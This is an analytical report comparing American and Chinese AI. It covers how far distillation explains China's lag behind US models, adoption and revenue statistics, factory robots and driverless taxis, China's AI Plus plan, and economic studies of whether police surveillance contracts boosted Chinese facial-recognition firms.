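The institute partly avoids this problem by using distillation experiments, which estimate the benefit directly. If distillation is worth k times as much compute, it removes ln k ÷ ln R of the lag, whatever the value of g. For example, if distillation removes half the lag from a 16-fold gap, it is worth four times as much compute.

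That is plausible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examined similar evidence and concluded that distillation might reduce the compute needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold. It also found that the saving depends heavily on the test. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, this saved several-fold in pre-training compute on a set of science questions but more than a hundredfold on a set of mathematics problems. DeepSeek could also use R1's complete reasoning, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI now hide most of their models' reasoning, so the experiments may overstate what a company can learn from a rival's model.

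High values of g do not prove that distillation is unimportant either. The MIRI analysis tracked the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute. If some developers trained these models on the outputs of stronger ones, part of the measured improvement in methods came from distillation. Measuring distillation's share would require knowing what data each developer used, which most keep secret.

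Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, quoted in the Hindustan Times, also estimates that the lag could almost double without distillation. Others think this is too high. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that outputs from frontier models are an excellent starting point for teaching a model to reason, but argues that they are far from the main source of Chinese progress. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the campaigns Anthropic described in February had a very mixed effect. He has also pointed out that strong reasoning usually requires a model to learn from its own trial and error on a large scale, which a developer cannot copy from someone else's answers.

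A better test of distillation's effect may come in 2027. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, although it expects distillers to find ways around them. If distillation shortens the Chinese lag by half a year, Chinese models should fall noticeably further behind. But the November rule on rented chips took effect at almost the same time, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. A longer lag could therefore be due to either the defences or the chip rule.

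### The Chinese denials and other explanations

Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware. DeepSeek gave the most specific denial when it published its work on R1 in Nature in September 2025. It told the journal's reviewers that R1 was not trained on reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the underlying model was trained on web pages, some of which contained AI-generated text. Such text could also explain why Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as ChatGPT or Claude. DeepSeek's statement covers one model and does not address Anthropic's later accusations.

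Chinese critics also see a political purpose in the accusations. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai points out that the White House issued its memo on distillation in April 2026, a day after a House committee advanced a package of export control bills. American officials may well have timed the memo to build support for tighter controls, but the timing has no bearing on whether the distillation took place.

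Talent is another possible explanation. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at NeurIPS, the field's main conference. But many of them work in the United States. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living, according to Epoch AI.

Chinese developers are also very good at saving compute. DeepSeek invented multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it generates text. *The Imitation Trap*, an article in the newsletter AI Under Heaven, credits Chinese laboratories with leading the world in this kind of research. But having few chips limits the experiments needed to discover such methods, and when DeepSeek publishes a method, American companies can use it too. An improvement that both sides adopt raises g and shortens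 the lag, but it doesn't change the gap in compute.

Published research and gossip help whoever is behind. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, several other developers built their own within months, sometimes with several times less compute. They knew the approach worked, so they could put all their effort into it. But developers who copy still have to run experiments of their own. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute on experiments than on training their final models, which they would not need to do if they could simply follow American methods.

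ChinaTalk calls all these benefits "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding close behind one another. A follower can, for example, buy the same specialised training data a few months later at a much lower price. On this view, China gains somewhat more than 6.5 months from American progress, but blocking distillation would remove only some of that gain.

### What Chinese developers think of their chances

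In the formula, a rival with less compute can follow closely but always stays behind, however fast methods improve. The lag reaches zero only when R equals 1, meaning both sides have equal compute. To get ahead with fewer chips, Chinese developers would need important ideas that American companies don't have.

Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, seems to agree. He banned his company's AI researchers from distilling other companies' models, reportedly in part to avoid angering the White House. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, which AI Under Heaven cites, he also argued that copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to surpass the original. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, had said in July 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it moved from imitation to original work.

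At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen, said a Chinese company had at most a 20% chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years. He said that OpenAI could devote enormous amounts of compute to research on its next models, while his own team used most of its compute to meet customers' demands. Yao Shunyu of Tencent was more optimistic at the same conference, but thought that much would depend on whether China could make enough advanced chips.

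Tang Jie of Z.ai said that the gap between the two countries might be "actually widening", even though his company had just listed its shares in Hong Kong, which gave him a reason to sound confident. Later measurements of the gap conflict. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were an average of four months behind in early 2026, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025, while the UK AI Security Institute found that their lag had shrunk.

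## Which country uses AI more, and for what

People in the United States and China probably use AI at similar rates. OpenAI and Anthropic earn about ten times as much from it as the six leading Chinese developers, but China has far more factory robots, and developers around the world have adopted its cheap open-weight models. If Jeffrey Ding is right that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it, these differences could matter more than a gap of a few months between the two countries' models.

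### How many people use AI

China's official figures come from the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which has surveyed internet use since 1997 and reports twice a year, according to the preface to its *第 57 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026). Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) reports that CNNIC counted more than 700 million users of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) by the end of June 2026, just over half the population.

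China Innovation Watch (2026), a newsletter, concluded that the United States still led China in AI use by comparing percentages of different populations. The American figure, 54.6%, comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, which covered adults aged 18 to 64 in August 2025. The Chinese figure, 42.8% for December 2025, is a share of people of all ages. China had 602 million users that month and roughly 960 million people aged 15 to 64. If every user were in that age group, the share would be 63%. If a sixth of the users were younger or older, it would be 52%, close to the American figure.

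To compare countries on the same basis, Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each who used a generative AI product in a given period. It uses anonymised data from its own products and adjusts for differences in devices and internet access. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) puts the United States at 31.3% in the first quarter, 21st in the world. China was at 16.4%, according to Forsal's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe*, a Polish report on the same data. The American share rose to 33.0% in the second quarter, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

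Microsoft's estimate for China is almost certainly much too low. It implies about 157 million users aged 15 to 64, yet ByteDance's chatbot Doubao alone has about 380 million monthly users of all ages. Our World in Data warns in *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) that Microsoft's coverage is limited in parts of China. Microsoft also finds far fewer American users than the Real-Time Population Survey does, so its data probably miss a lot of use everywhere.

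| Measure | Date | Population counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese official survey | December 2025 | Everyone | 42.8% | – |
| Chinese official survey | June 2026 | Everyone | Just over 50% | – |
| Real-Time Population Survey | August 2025 | Ages 18 to 64 | – | 54.6% |
| Microsoft | January to March 2026 | Ages 15 to 64 | 16.4% | 31.3% |

None of these figures measures how much people use AI. Microsoft counts someone who visited a chatbot once the same as someone who works with one all day. Most Chinese use appears fairly simple. According to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026), 76% of users ask AI questions, 48% process images or video with it, and 36% use it for work summaries, meeting minutes or presentations.

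Each country mostly uses its own apps, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China. After Doubao, the most popular Chinese chatbots are Alibaba's Qwen, with about 170 million monthly users, and DeepSeek, with about 130 million. 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%* takes these figures from QuestMobile, a Chinese data company. ChatGPT has about 900 million weekly users, but they are spread over most of the world.

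### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% said yes from December 2025 to early May 2026. Most American firms are tiny, which lowers the average. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that the 18% of firms using AI in the winter of 2025 to 2026 employed 32% of workers. Poleg's *Data Dashboard* shows that by August 9, 2026, about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest were using AI.

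Estimates of how many US firms use AI depend heavily on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms only about AI used in "producing goods or services", but it then broadened the question to "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). About 9% of firms said yes in June 2025, and about 18% did at the end of the year. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, calculates that adoption grew by 68% in the year to September, before the change. At that pace, 9% in June would have become about 12% by December, so the new wording probably accounts for most of the increase. Allen also cites a survey in which about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025. Many of them may have used it without their employers' knowledge.

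The nearest Chinese figure covers only manufacturers. According to CNNIC's report, more than 30% of those "above a designated size" had adopted AI by June 2026. That threshold excludes companies with less than 20 million yuan (about $3 million) in annual revenue, which are the least likely to use AI. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* shows that US manufacturing is in the lower half of sectors for AI use. Chinese factories may therefore be ahead of American ones. But the Census Bureau asks about AI use in the past two weeks, while the Chinese figure might include factories that tried AI and gave it up.

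Other Chinese figures are even harder to interpret. China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, has cited data from the research company IDC that put AI use in Chinese industry at 9.6% in 2024 and 47.5% in 2025, according to China Innovation Watch. The 2025 figure is well above CNNIC's figure for mid-2026, so IDC and CNNIC must define either industry or AI use differently. The fivefold rise in one year suggests that IDC's definition is loose.

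### Why American companies earn ten times as much

The gap in revenue is much clearer. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists an October 2026 finding that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The estimates are for annualised revenue, usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12.

| Company | Annualised AI revenue, about September 2026 |
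|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | $4 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | $1 billion |
| DeepSeek | $1 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |

The Chinese companies' total is $11 billion, about 10% of the two American companies' $105 billion. Rhodium Group, a research firm, also put the share at about 10%, although it estimated DeepSeek's revenue at only $500 million, according to Exame's *OpenAI e Anthropic faturam 10 vezes mais que todas as IAs chinesas* (2026). The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover selling access to models, so they leave out some of their AI revenue. The totals also exclude Google and Microsoft on the American side and Tencent and Baidu on the Chinese side.

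Chinese models could be used more than a tenth as much as American ones despite earning a tenth of the revenue, because they are much cheaper. A typical task costs $2 to $4 on Anthropic's models and between 4 and 50 cents on Chinese ones, according to Expansión's *Los modelos chinos de IA generan 10 veces menos ingresos* (2026). If the average were $3 for the American companies and 30 cents for the Chinese ones, a tenth of the revenue would pay for the same number of tasks. However, customers who pay ten times as much for American models presumably get something extra, such as fewer mistakes in long programming tasks.

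Chinese developers also lose revenue by giving their models away. On August 26, 2026, Z.ai released the weights of its GLM 5.3 Flash and began selling access to the model through OpenRouter, a website where developers can use many models. A day later, 12 other companies were offering the model there. By mid-September, the number had risen to 26, eight of which charged less. In 20 days, Z.ai's share of the model's traffic fell from 88% to 22%, although total use of the model grew by 17%. 张 reports that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of the money customers spend on its models.

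Selling to consumers does not make up for this. In both countries, most people use chatbots for free. About 6% of the users of MiniMax's apps paid for them in the first nine months of 2025, similar to ChatGPT's roughly 5%. But MiniMax's video service starts at about 55 yuan (roughly $8) a month, while ChatGPT Plus costs $20.

ByteDance can profit from AI without charging for it. Its video model has made short serial dramas very cheap to produce. Producers released about 128,000 of them in the first quarter of 2026, nearly four times as many as in all of 2025, and AI generated more than 95% of the new ones. The producers then buy advertising on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. ByteDance's $4 billion does not include this advertising revenue.

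Revenue also reflects where the sellers are based, which may differ from where people use the product. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) reports that MiniMax earned 73% of its 2025 revenue outside China, and OpenAI and Anthropic have customers all over the world. The tenfold revenue gap is therefore good evidence that American companies dominate the paid market, but weaker evidence about which country uses more AI.

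### Factory robots

China's clearest lead is in industrial robots, the programmable arms that weld, lift and assemble. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted about 295,000 new robots in Chinese factories in 2024, or 54% of the world total, compared with about 34,000 in American factories. China had more than 2 million in operation.

China has so many industrial robots largely because it has so many factories, and whether it leads the United States in robots per worker depends on which workers are counted. For 2023 the International Federation of Robotics reported 470 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in China and 295 in the United States. Since China had 1.76 million robots that year, its ratio implies a manufacturing workforce of about 37 million. But more than 100 million people work in Chinese manufacturing when small firms and the self-employed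 are included, which would lower China's figure to about 175 and put it behind the United States.

Most of these robots also repeat fixed movements and do not need AI in the modern sense. But a factory that already has robots, sensors and engineers can add AI more easily, and Chinese firms are trying to do this. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026) describes a RAND study of AI developers in both countries. The study found that Chinese developers concentrate more on robotics, driverless vehicles, manufacturing, transport and energy, while American developers concentrate more on software, health care, scientific research and cybersecurity. In both countries, only about a fifth of the developers build general-purpose models. RAND counted companies rather than customers, so the study shows where developers hope to sell AI, which may differ from where people use it.

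China's lead is newer in humanoid robots, which do rely on AI to move and handle objects. CNNIC's report forecasts that Chinese companies will make more than 100,000 of them in 2026. Unitree, the best-known manufacturer, already makes a profit of about $87 million by its own adjusted measure, according to Fortune (2026). But many of the early buyers have been universities and research laboratories, so high production does not yet show that humanoids do much useful work.

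### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are easier to compare, because a ride is much the same thing in both countries. In 2025 Waymo, a sister company of Google, gave more than 14 million rides, and Baidu's Apollo Go gave about 10 million, by the companies' own counts. Relative to its home country's population, Waymo gave about six times as many rides. Including the smaller Chinese operators Pony.ai and WeRide would reduce the difference somewhat. Apollo Go operated in more cities than Waymo. In October 2025 it was in 22 cities, including a few outside China, and was giving about 250,000 rides a week. Waymo was giving more than half a million a week by November 18, 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

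Both companies have had setbacks. On March 31, 2026, a system failure stopped many Apollo Go cars, some with passengers inside, in traffic in Wuhan, the company's largest market. On November 11, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars drove into a construction closure. Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but its cars kept running on city streets.

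Waymo gave more driverless taxi rides than China's Apollo Go in 2025, even though opposition has kept Waymo out of some large American markets. In February 2026, for example, New York's governor withdrew a proposal to allow commercial driverless taxis outside New York City because the legislature did not support it. Driverless taxis threaten the jobs of people who can protest and vote, so this is where one would most expect authoritarian rule to help. Taxi drivers in Wuhan complained in 2024 that Apollo Go was taking their customers, but the service continued to grow. Weak local opposition may help Chinese operators open in new cities.

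### Chinese models abroad

Chinese developers have done best abroad with open-weight models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that models from Chinese developers made up 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in the year to August 2025, slightly more than the 15.8% for American developers. Downloads are a crude measure of use, because one company may download a model thousands of times if its servers fetch a new copy whenever they restart, while another may download it once and serve millions of people.

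People therefore often cite traffic on OpenRouter, a site where developers can send requests to hundreds of models through one account and switch between them by changing a line of code. The site publishes how many tokens, or pieces of text, each model processes. Chinese models' share rose from around 20% in June 2025 to 48% by the end of June 2026, according to Bloomberg figures that the Finnish fund manager Evli (2026) cites. In September 2026 Chinese models had 46.4% and American ones 35.7%, according to Exame.

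OpenRouter covers a small and unusual part of the market. Its customers are mostly developers who are willing to switch models to save money, so cheap models do better there than elsewhere. Large companies generally buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider, and people who use ChatGPT or Doubao don't go through OpenRouter. Its data also leave out anyone who downloads a Chinese model and runs it on their own computers, which understates the use of Chinese models.

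Counting tokens also favours cheap models. Anthropic processed only 14.8% of OpenRouter's tokens but received more than half of customers' spending there. On average, customers therefore paid at least 5.8 times as much per token for Anthropic's models as for other companies' models. A developer might have a Chinese model sort a million routine documents and save the hardest programming for Claude.

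Even so, the growth in the Chinese share is real, and it comes from customers whom Chinese officials cannot order to use Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reported in July that American start-ups and even Fortune 500 companies were quietly using Chinese models to control their spending on AI. In October Amazon added Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to its cloud service and agreed to share the revenue.

In poorer countries, price and access matter even more. The Decoder's *UAE leads with 64% AI adoption rate* reports Microsoft's finding that DeepSeek gained ground in 2025 in Africa and in countries under sanctions. DeepSeek's chatbot is free, and American companies do not offer their services in some sanctioned countries, such as Russia and Iran.

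### What the AI Plus plan orders

The Chinese government is trying to speed up AI adoption at home. On August 26, 2025, the State Council issued its "AI Plus" plan, which calls for using AI in six areas: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The plan aims for "new-generation intelligent terminals, agents and other applications" to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and for China to have a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035.

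This goal is less demanding than VandeHei's description of it as integrating AI across 90% of the economy. An intelligent terminal can be a phone, a car or a pair of glasses with AI features, and the plan does not specify what the 90% is a percentage of. China could get much closer to the target just through people replacing their old phones.

The plan contains no budget and leaves ministries and local governments to turn it into projects. In January 2026 the industry ministry and seven other departments issued a plan for manufacturing. By 2027 they want three to five general-purpose models deeply integrated across the sector, 1,000 high-level industrial agents, 100 good industrial datasets and 500 typical applications. Officials can check most of these targets by counting, but the number of agents doesn't show whether factories are making fewer faulty parts.

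Many cities give companies vouchers that cover part of the cost of renting computing power. Some also subsidise "one-person companies", in which a single entrepreneur builds a business around AI agents, as Fortune (2026) reported in April. The central government can also instruct the large companies it owns, which dominate industries such as electricity, oil, banking and telecoms. In 2024, more than a year before the plan, it told them to adopt AI.

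### Useful adoption and reported adoption

The largest increase in Chinese use came before the plan, according to official figures. Xinhua's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln* (2025) reports that China had 249 million generative AI users in December 2024 and 515 million in June 2025. The most likely cause is DeepSeek's R1, which came out in January 2025 and led Chinese companies to offer similar chatbots for free.

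| Half-year | New users in China | In relation to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 266 million | Before |
| July to December 2025 | 87 million | The plan came out in August |
| January to June 2026 | About 100 million | After |

These numbers show that the plan did not start the boom. It may still have had an effect, because growth usually slows when fewer people are left to join.

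Orders probably matter more in state-controlled organisations, though these also rushed to adopt AI before the plan. In February 2025 Shenzhen's Futian district announced that 70 "digital employees" based on DeepSeek had started work in its offices. By that spring at least 300 Chinese hospitals were using DeepSeek's models. Medical researchers warned in JAMA that this might be "too fast, too soon", because the models could give plausible but false answers and doctors might rely on them too much. Hospitals in such a system can clearly install AI quickly, but it is less clear that patients benefit.

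Chinese officials also have a motive to exaggerate adoption. Something similar happened with earlier software, and in December 2023 the Communist Party's cyberspace commission told local governments to stop making staff check in to official apps and collect points on them, which it called "formalism at the fingertips". The party thus recognised that orders to use software could produce much activity and little benefit. The large discrepancy between the figures for AI in Chinese industry is another reason to be careful with official counts, though it could have an innocent explanation.

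Company accounts provide a check that does not depend on officials' reports. In 2025 Z.ai earned 73.7% of its revenue by installing models on customers' own computers, and its job advertisements name government bodies and state-owned companies as target customers, according to Wu and colleagues. Such customers should have been among the first to respond to the plan. But in the first half of 2026 installations brought in only 13.5% of Z.ai's revenue. The company had chosen to cut back on them because each needed its own delivery and maintenance, and had moved towards selling standard access to its models over the internet. The percentage also fell because Z.ai's other sales grew so fast. State customers may therefore not have bought less than before, but they did not drive Z.ai's growth.

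Chinese demand is growing quickly, and customers are willing to pay. ByteDance earned about $221 million in 2025 from selling access to its models, and by September 2026 it was earning about $4 billion a year. Some buyers may be responding to the AI Plus plan. But Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue also rose, from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, without a national target. ByteDance grew faster, though from a much smaller base. Better models seem to have raised demand in both countries.

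The best test of the plan would compare the output of similar Chinese firms in cities that pushed AI hard and cities that did not. The evidence so far suggests that ordering public bodies to use AI can make them install it sooner, but it does not show whether they get better results.

### Which Chinese leads come from authoritarian rule

China has been the world's largest market for factory robots since 2013, so its lead in them owes little to the AI Plus plan. The Chinese government subsidised robots, but elected governments have done so too, and South Korea, a democracy, has many more robots per manufacturing worker than either China or the United States. Chinese AI companies concentrate on factories and vehicles because of the same industrial base. For example, a company that wants to sell AI for inspecting batteries will find most of its customers in China.

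Chinese models are popular abroad because they are cheap and have open weights. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot released their weights partly because customers outside China would otherwise have had little reason to try their models. American companies could do the same, and Meta did so for several years. The Chinese government has encouraged open models, but it has no control over whether programmers in other countries choose them.

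Public attitudes also help AI adoption in China. In a 2024 Ipsos survey cited in Stanford University's AI Index, 83% of people in China thought products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Censorship may have made the Chinese answers more positive, since state media cover AI favourably and people may hesitate to criticise a national priority. But the figures were almost as high in Indonesia (80%) and Thailand (77%), where the press is freer. People in countries that have recently grown richer tend to expect more from new technology.

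Authoritarian countries in general do not use more AI either. By Microsoft's measure, the United Arab Emirates (70.1%) and Singapore (64.3%), neither of them a full democracy, had by far the highest usage in the second quarter of 2026, but the democracies Ireland, France and Norway came next with nearly 50%. All five are rich and well connected to the internet, and the first two are also very small. South Korea had the largest increase that quarter, from 37.1% to 40.6%. Microsoft attributed an earlier surge there to government policy, much better Korean-language models, and the popularity of AI-generated pictures in the style of a Japanese animation studio.

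That leaves a few uses for which authoritarian rule might matter, including police surveillance. A Chinese mayor can let driverless taxis expand over the objections of taxi drivers, and the party can tell hospitals, ministries and state-owned companies to install a model within months. Democracies can direct their public services too, but their hospitals risk lawsuits and press criticism if they buy a bad system. Chinese hospitals face less of either risk, so they can adopt AI faster but are also likely to take longer to discover when a system does not work.

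## Does state surveillance produce better AI?

Police surveillance has probably helped Chinese companies make more facial-recognition software. There is little sign that it has helped them build language models, which matter far more to the competition now.

The evidence on facial recognition comes from a group of economists that includes Martin Beraja of MIT and David Yang of Harvard. Their theory of "AI-tocracy" is that unrest leads the police to buy AI, which then reduces unrest, and that the purchases make its suppliers more innovative. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested each of these links with Chinese data.

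### Unrest and police purchases

The researchers took 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports around the world. The incidents include protests, public demands and threats, such as boycott threats. They then searched almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 Chinese companies that work on facial recognition. Of these, 1,095 had won at least one contract from the police or another security agency. In 2018, for example, a city police force in the northeastern province of Heilongjiang ordered a system covering at least 30 million people.

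Police bought more AI after unrest in their prefecture, usually a city and the surrounding countryside. When unrest was one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) higher, police AI contracts in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. Purchases were only slightly above normal just before the unrest. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of those hires were for desk jobs.

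This does not prove that unrest caused the purchases, because a city whose economy is changing fast may have both more protests and a police force with more money to spend. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which police budgets do not affect. Suppose protests break out around the country one day. A thunderstorm keeps people at home in one city, while another has clear skies and a demonstration. If police in the second city then buy more AI, the demonstration is a more likely reason than the local economy, because the storm hit the first city by chance.

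The researchers started with 18 daily weather measurements, such as rain, wind and visibility. They combined these with one another and with a record of whether unrest had occurred elsewhere in China that day. An algorithm picked the combinations that best predicted local unrest, and the researchers added up the predictions for each quarter. A one-standard-deviation increase in predicted unrest raised police purchases by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, a larger effect than in the simple comparison.

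One weakness of the method is that weather alone predicted unrest poorly, so the result depends on combining weather with unrest elsewhere, and that unrest isn't random. The estimate would also be biased if storms changed police purchases directly, for instance by damaging cameras. The algorithm splits the data at random, and the published estimate comes from a single split. Over 100 splits the median estimate was 0.24, close to the simple comparison, so the effect looks real but smaller than the published estimate.

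It also leaves most police purchases unexplained. The average prefecture had 2.4 incidents of unrest and 1.7 police AI contracts a quarter, and the standard deviations were 18.5 incidents and 3.5 contracts. If purchases rise in proportion to unrest, the number of contracts due to unrest in an average prefecture is:

(2.4 ÷ 18.5) × 0.2 × 3.5 ≈ 0.09 contracts

That is about 5% of the 1.7 contracts, or 10% with the larger estimate from the weather method. The other purchases may still reflect fear of future protests. They may also reflect ordinary crime and traffic control.

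### Whether the software reduces protest

Beraja and colleagues found that the same weather that favored protest led to less unrest where the police had already bought more AI. They studied the effect of weather because police buy the most AI where they expect trouble, which would distort a simple comparison of unrest in places with more and less police AI. An increase of one standard deviation in police AI reduced the weather's effect on unrest by a quarter, and an increase of one standard deviation in AI and cameras together reduced it by at least half. AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks made no difference, and neither did cameras without AI.

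The estimate for AI without cameras is uncertain. In the baseline version, it is statistically significant only at the 10% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a result this large up to 10% of the time. It very narrowly misses the 5% standard economists usually use, and two of the three other versions meet that standard. But the baseline result is compatible with anything from no reduction to a reduction of about half.

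The study also measures unrest through news reports. If police forces that buy AI also get better at keeping protests out of the news, the data will show a decline even if unrest never fell. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese authorities have generally not censored reports of local unrest. They also found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are.

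This link matters less for AI development than the other two. Companies would gain from police contracts even if their software did nothing to stop protests, as long as officials believed it worked.

### What the contracts did for the companies

Beraja and colleagues call a police contract "politically motivated" if the prefecture had above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Within two years of its first such contract, a company had registered about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About five of them were for commercial customers, such as shops that want to recognise their visitors. Before the contract, these companies had not been growing unusually fast.

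A company that wins a police contract also gains money and government connections, which might explain its growth. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared these companies with others in places with similar levels of unrest whose first contract came from a public body such as a hospital, school or bank.

| Comparison, two years after the first contract | Extra products | Of which commercial |
|---|---|---|
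| Politically motivated police contract against no contract | 10.7 | 5.1 |
| The same, using unrest predicted from the weather | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| Police contract against another government contract | 9.8 | 5.5 |
| The same, adjusted for company size and contract value | 4.0 (not significant) | 2.0 (not significant) |
| The same adjustment, using unrest predicted from the weather | 4.1 | 1.6 |

Adjusting for company size and contract value removes more than half of the advantage that police contracts have over other government contracts. The remainder is statistically significant in only one of the two versions. Beraja and colleagues think the adjustment goes too far, because a large contract is one way police demand helps a company. That is a fair objection if the question is whether police money helps. But any government can spend money on software, and the adjusted figures are a better guide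 to whether police work offers something more than money.

A "product" here means a new program or major upgrade that a company registered with the industry ministry. Ten registrations might be ten useful inventions, or one camera system adapted for ten customers. Beraja and colleagues found much the same pattern when they counted only major releases, and when they counted only software that recognises faces in video, an especially difficult task. But they acknowledge that the products are generally "micro-inventions", small advances that do not shift the frontier much.

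Exports are a better sign of quality, since foreign customers can buy elsewhere. Companies with a politically motivated police contract were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies with other government contracts, which Beraja and colleagues describe as a tripling. However, only about 1% of the companies with such police contracts, about a dozen at most, exported anything between 2014 and 2021. The estimate also gives more weight to companies with many subsidiaries, so a few large groups could strongly influence it.

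Companies without contracts that were based in places with unrest registered about 24 more products over the next two years, more than twice the gain of the companies that won contracts. Beraja and colleagues see this as a hint that the benefits spread. A gain this large might also mean that unrest tends to happen in cities where the software industry is growing anyway.

The political motive does not seem essential. Police contracts that followed calm quarters led to nearly as much commercial software as those that followed unrest. Companies in democracies also sell to the police. Beraja and colleagues compare the benefits in China to those of American defense research, which helped create the internet, and also mention Israel's military and the French nuclear program. They do not claim that repression is the main source of Chinese innovation. In *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges*, Beraja told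 MIT News that the findings do not contradict the evidence that democratic institutions produce more growth over time.

The amount that the police buy and the data they hand over could be specific to authoritarian rule. A democracy could match the purchases if its voters were willing to pay for them, but the data would be harder to match because courts and privacy laws limit what its police can record and share.

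### The value of police data

To find out how much the data matters, *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) compares "data-rich" police contracts with other police contracts. A contract is data-rich if the prefecture had an above-median number of high-resolution cameras per resident when the police awarded it. More cameras per resident record the same face more often and from more angles, which helps an algorithm learn to recognise it. A company can then reuse the data, or the algorithm it trained on the data, in products for private customers.

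Over three years, companies with data-rich contracts produced 1.9 more commercial products than companies with data-poor contracts, an increase of 20.2% over the level before the contract. They also produced 2.9 more products for government, an increase of 51.9%. But companies with data-poor contracts also added about 5.8 commercial products. The extra data therefore accounts for about a quarter of the commercial gain in the data-rich group (1.9 of 7.7 products). Some of the remaining gain may also come from data, since a police force with fewer cameras still has some footage to share.

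Companies that won data-rich contracts were already older and better funded, with average capital of $35 million compared with $20 million for the others. Yet the two groups had been releasing software at similar rates before their contracts. The difference in releases after the contracts remained when Beraja and colleagues adjusted for the companies' age and funding, the value of the contract and the wealth of the prefecture, and when they left out Beijing and Shanghai. The study's weakest point is that they could not see what data each company received and had to infer it from the number of cameras.

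People in the industry thought the data was valuable. The founder of a leading Chinese AI company said in 2019 that the government was the biggest source of data for such companies. Li Keqiang, then China's premier, said the same year that government agencies controlled 80% of the country's data.

Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage* describes the research as evidence that states like China may have an "inherent and decisive advantage" over democracies in facial recognition. Two extra commercial products in three years is hardly decisive for any one company, although the benefit could add up over hundreds of companies. A ranking by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology gives the claim more support. At the time of the AI-tocracy study, Chinese companies held the top four places for facial-recognition accuracy, and the rest of the top ten included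 one Russian company and five from other countries.

### Sales of surveillance technology abroad

If police demand made Chinese companies better at surveillance, foreign customers should want to buy from them. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals from 2008 to 2021, collected largely from company announcements and news reports. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Chinese companies sold to 83 of the world's 100 largest economies, and American companies sold to 57.

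China's lead in the number of deals is fairly small, but it stands out more when compared with China's other exports. The researchers examined whether pairs of countries traded in surveillance AI and in other advanced technologies, such as robots and genomic products. China's advantage over other exporters was 47 percentage points larger in surveillance AI than in the other technologies. The comparison is slightly imperfect because the figures for the other technologies come from customs statistics, which have no category for AI.

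Relative to its other advanced exports, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American exports showed no such difference. Autocracies and weak democracies bought more surveillance AI from China in years when they had more unrest, while mature democracies did not. Still, mature democracies accounted for about half of China's deals.

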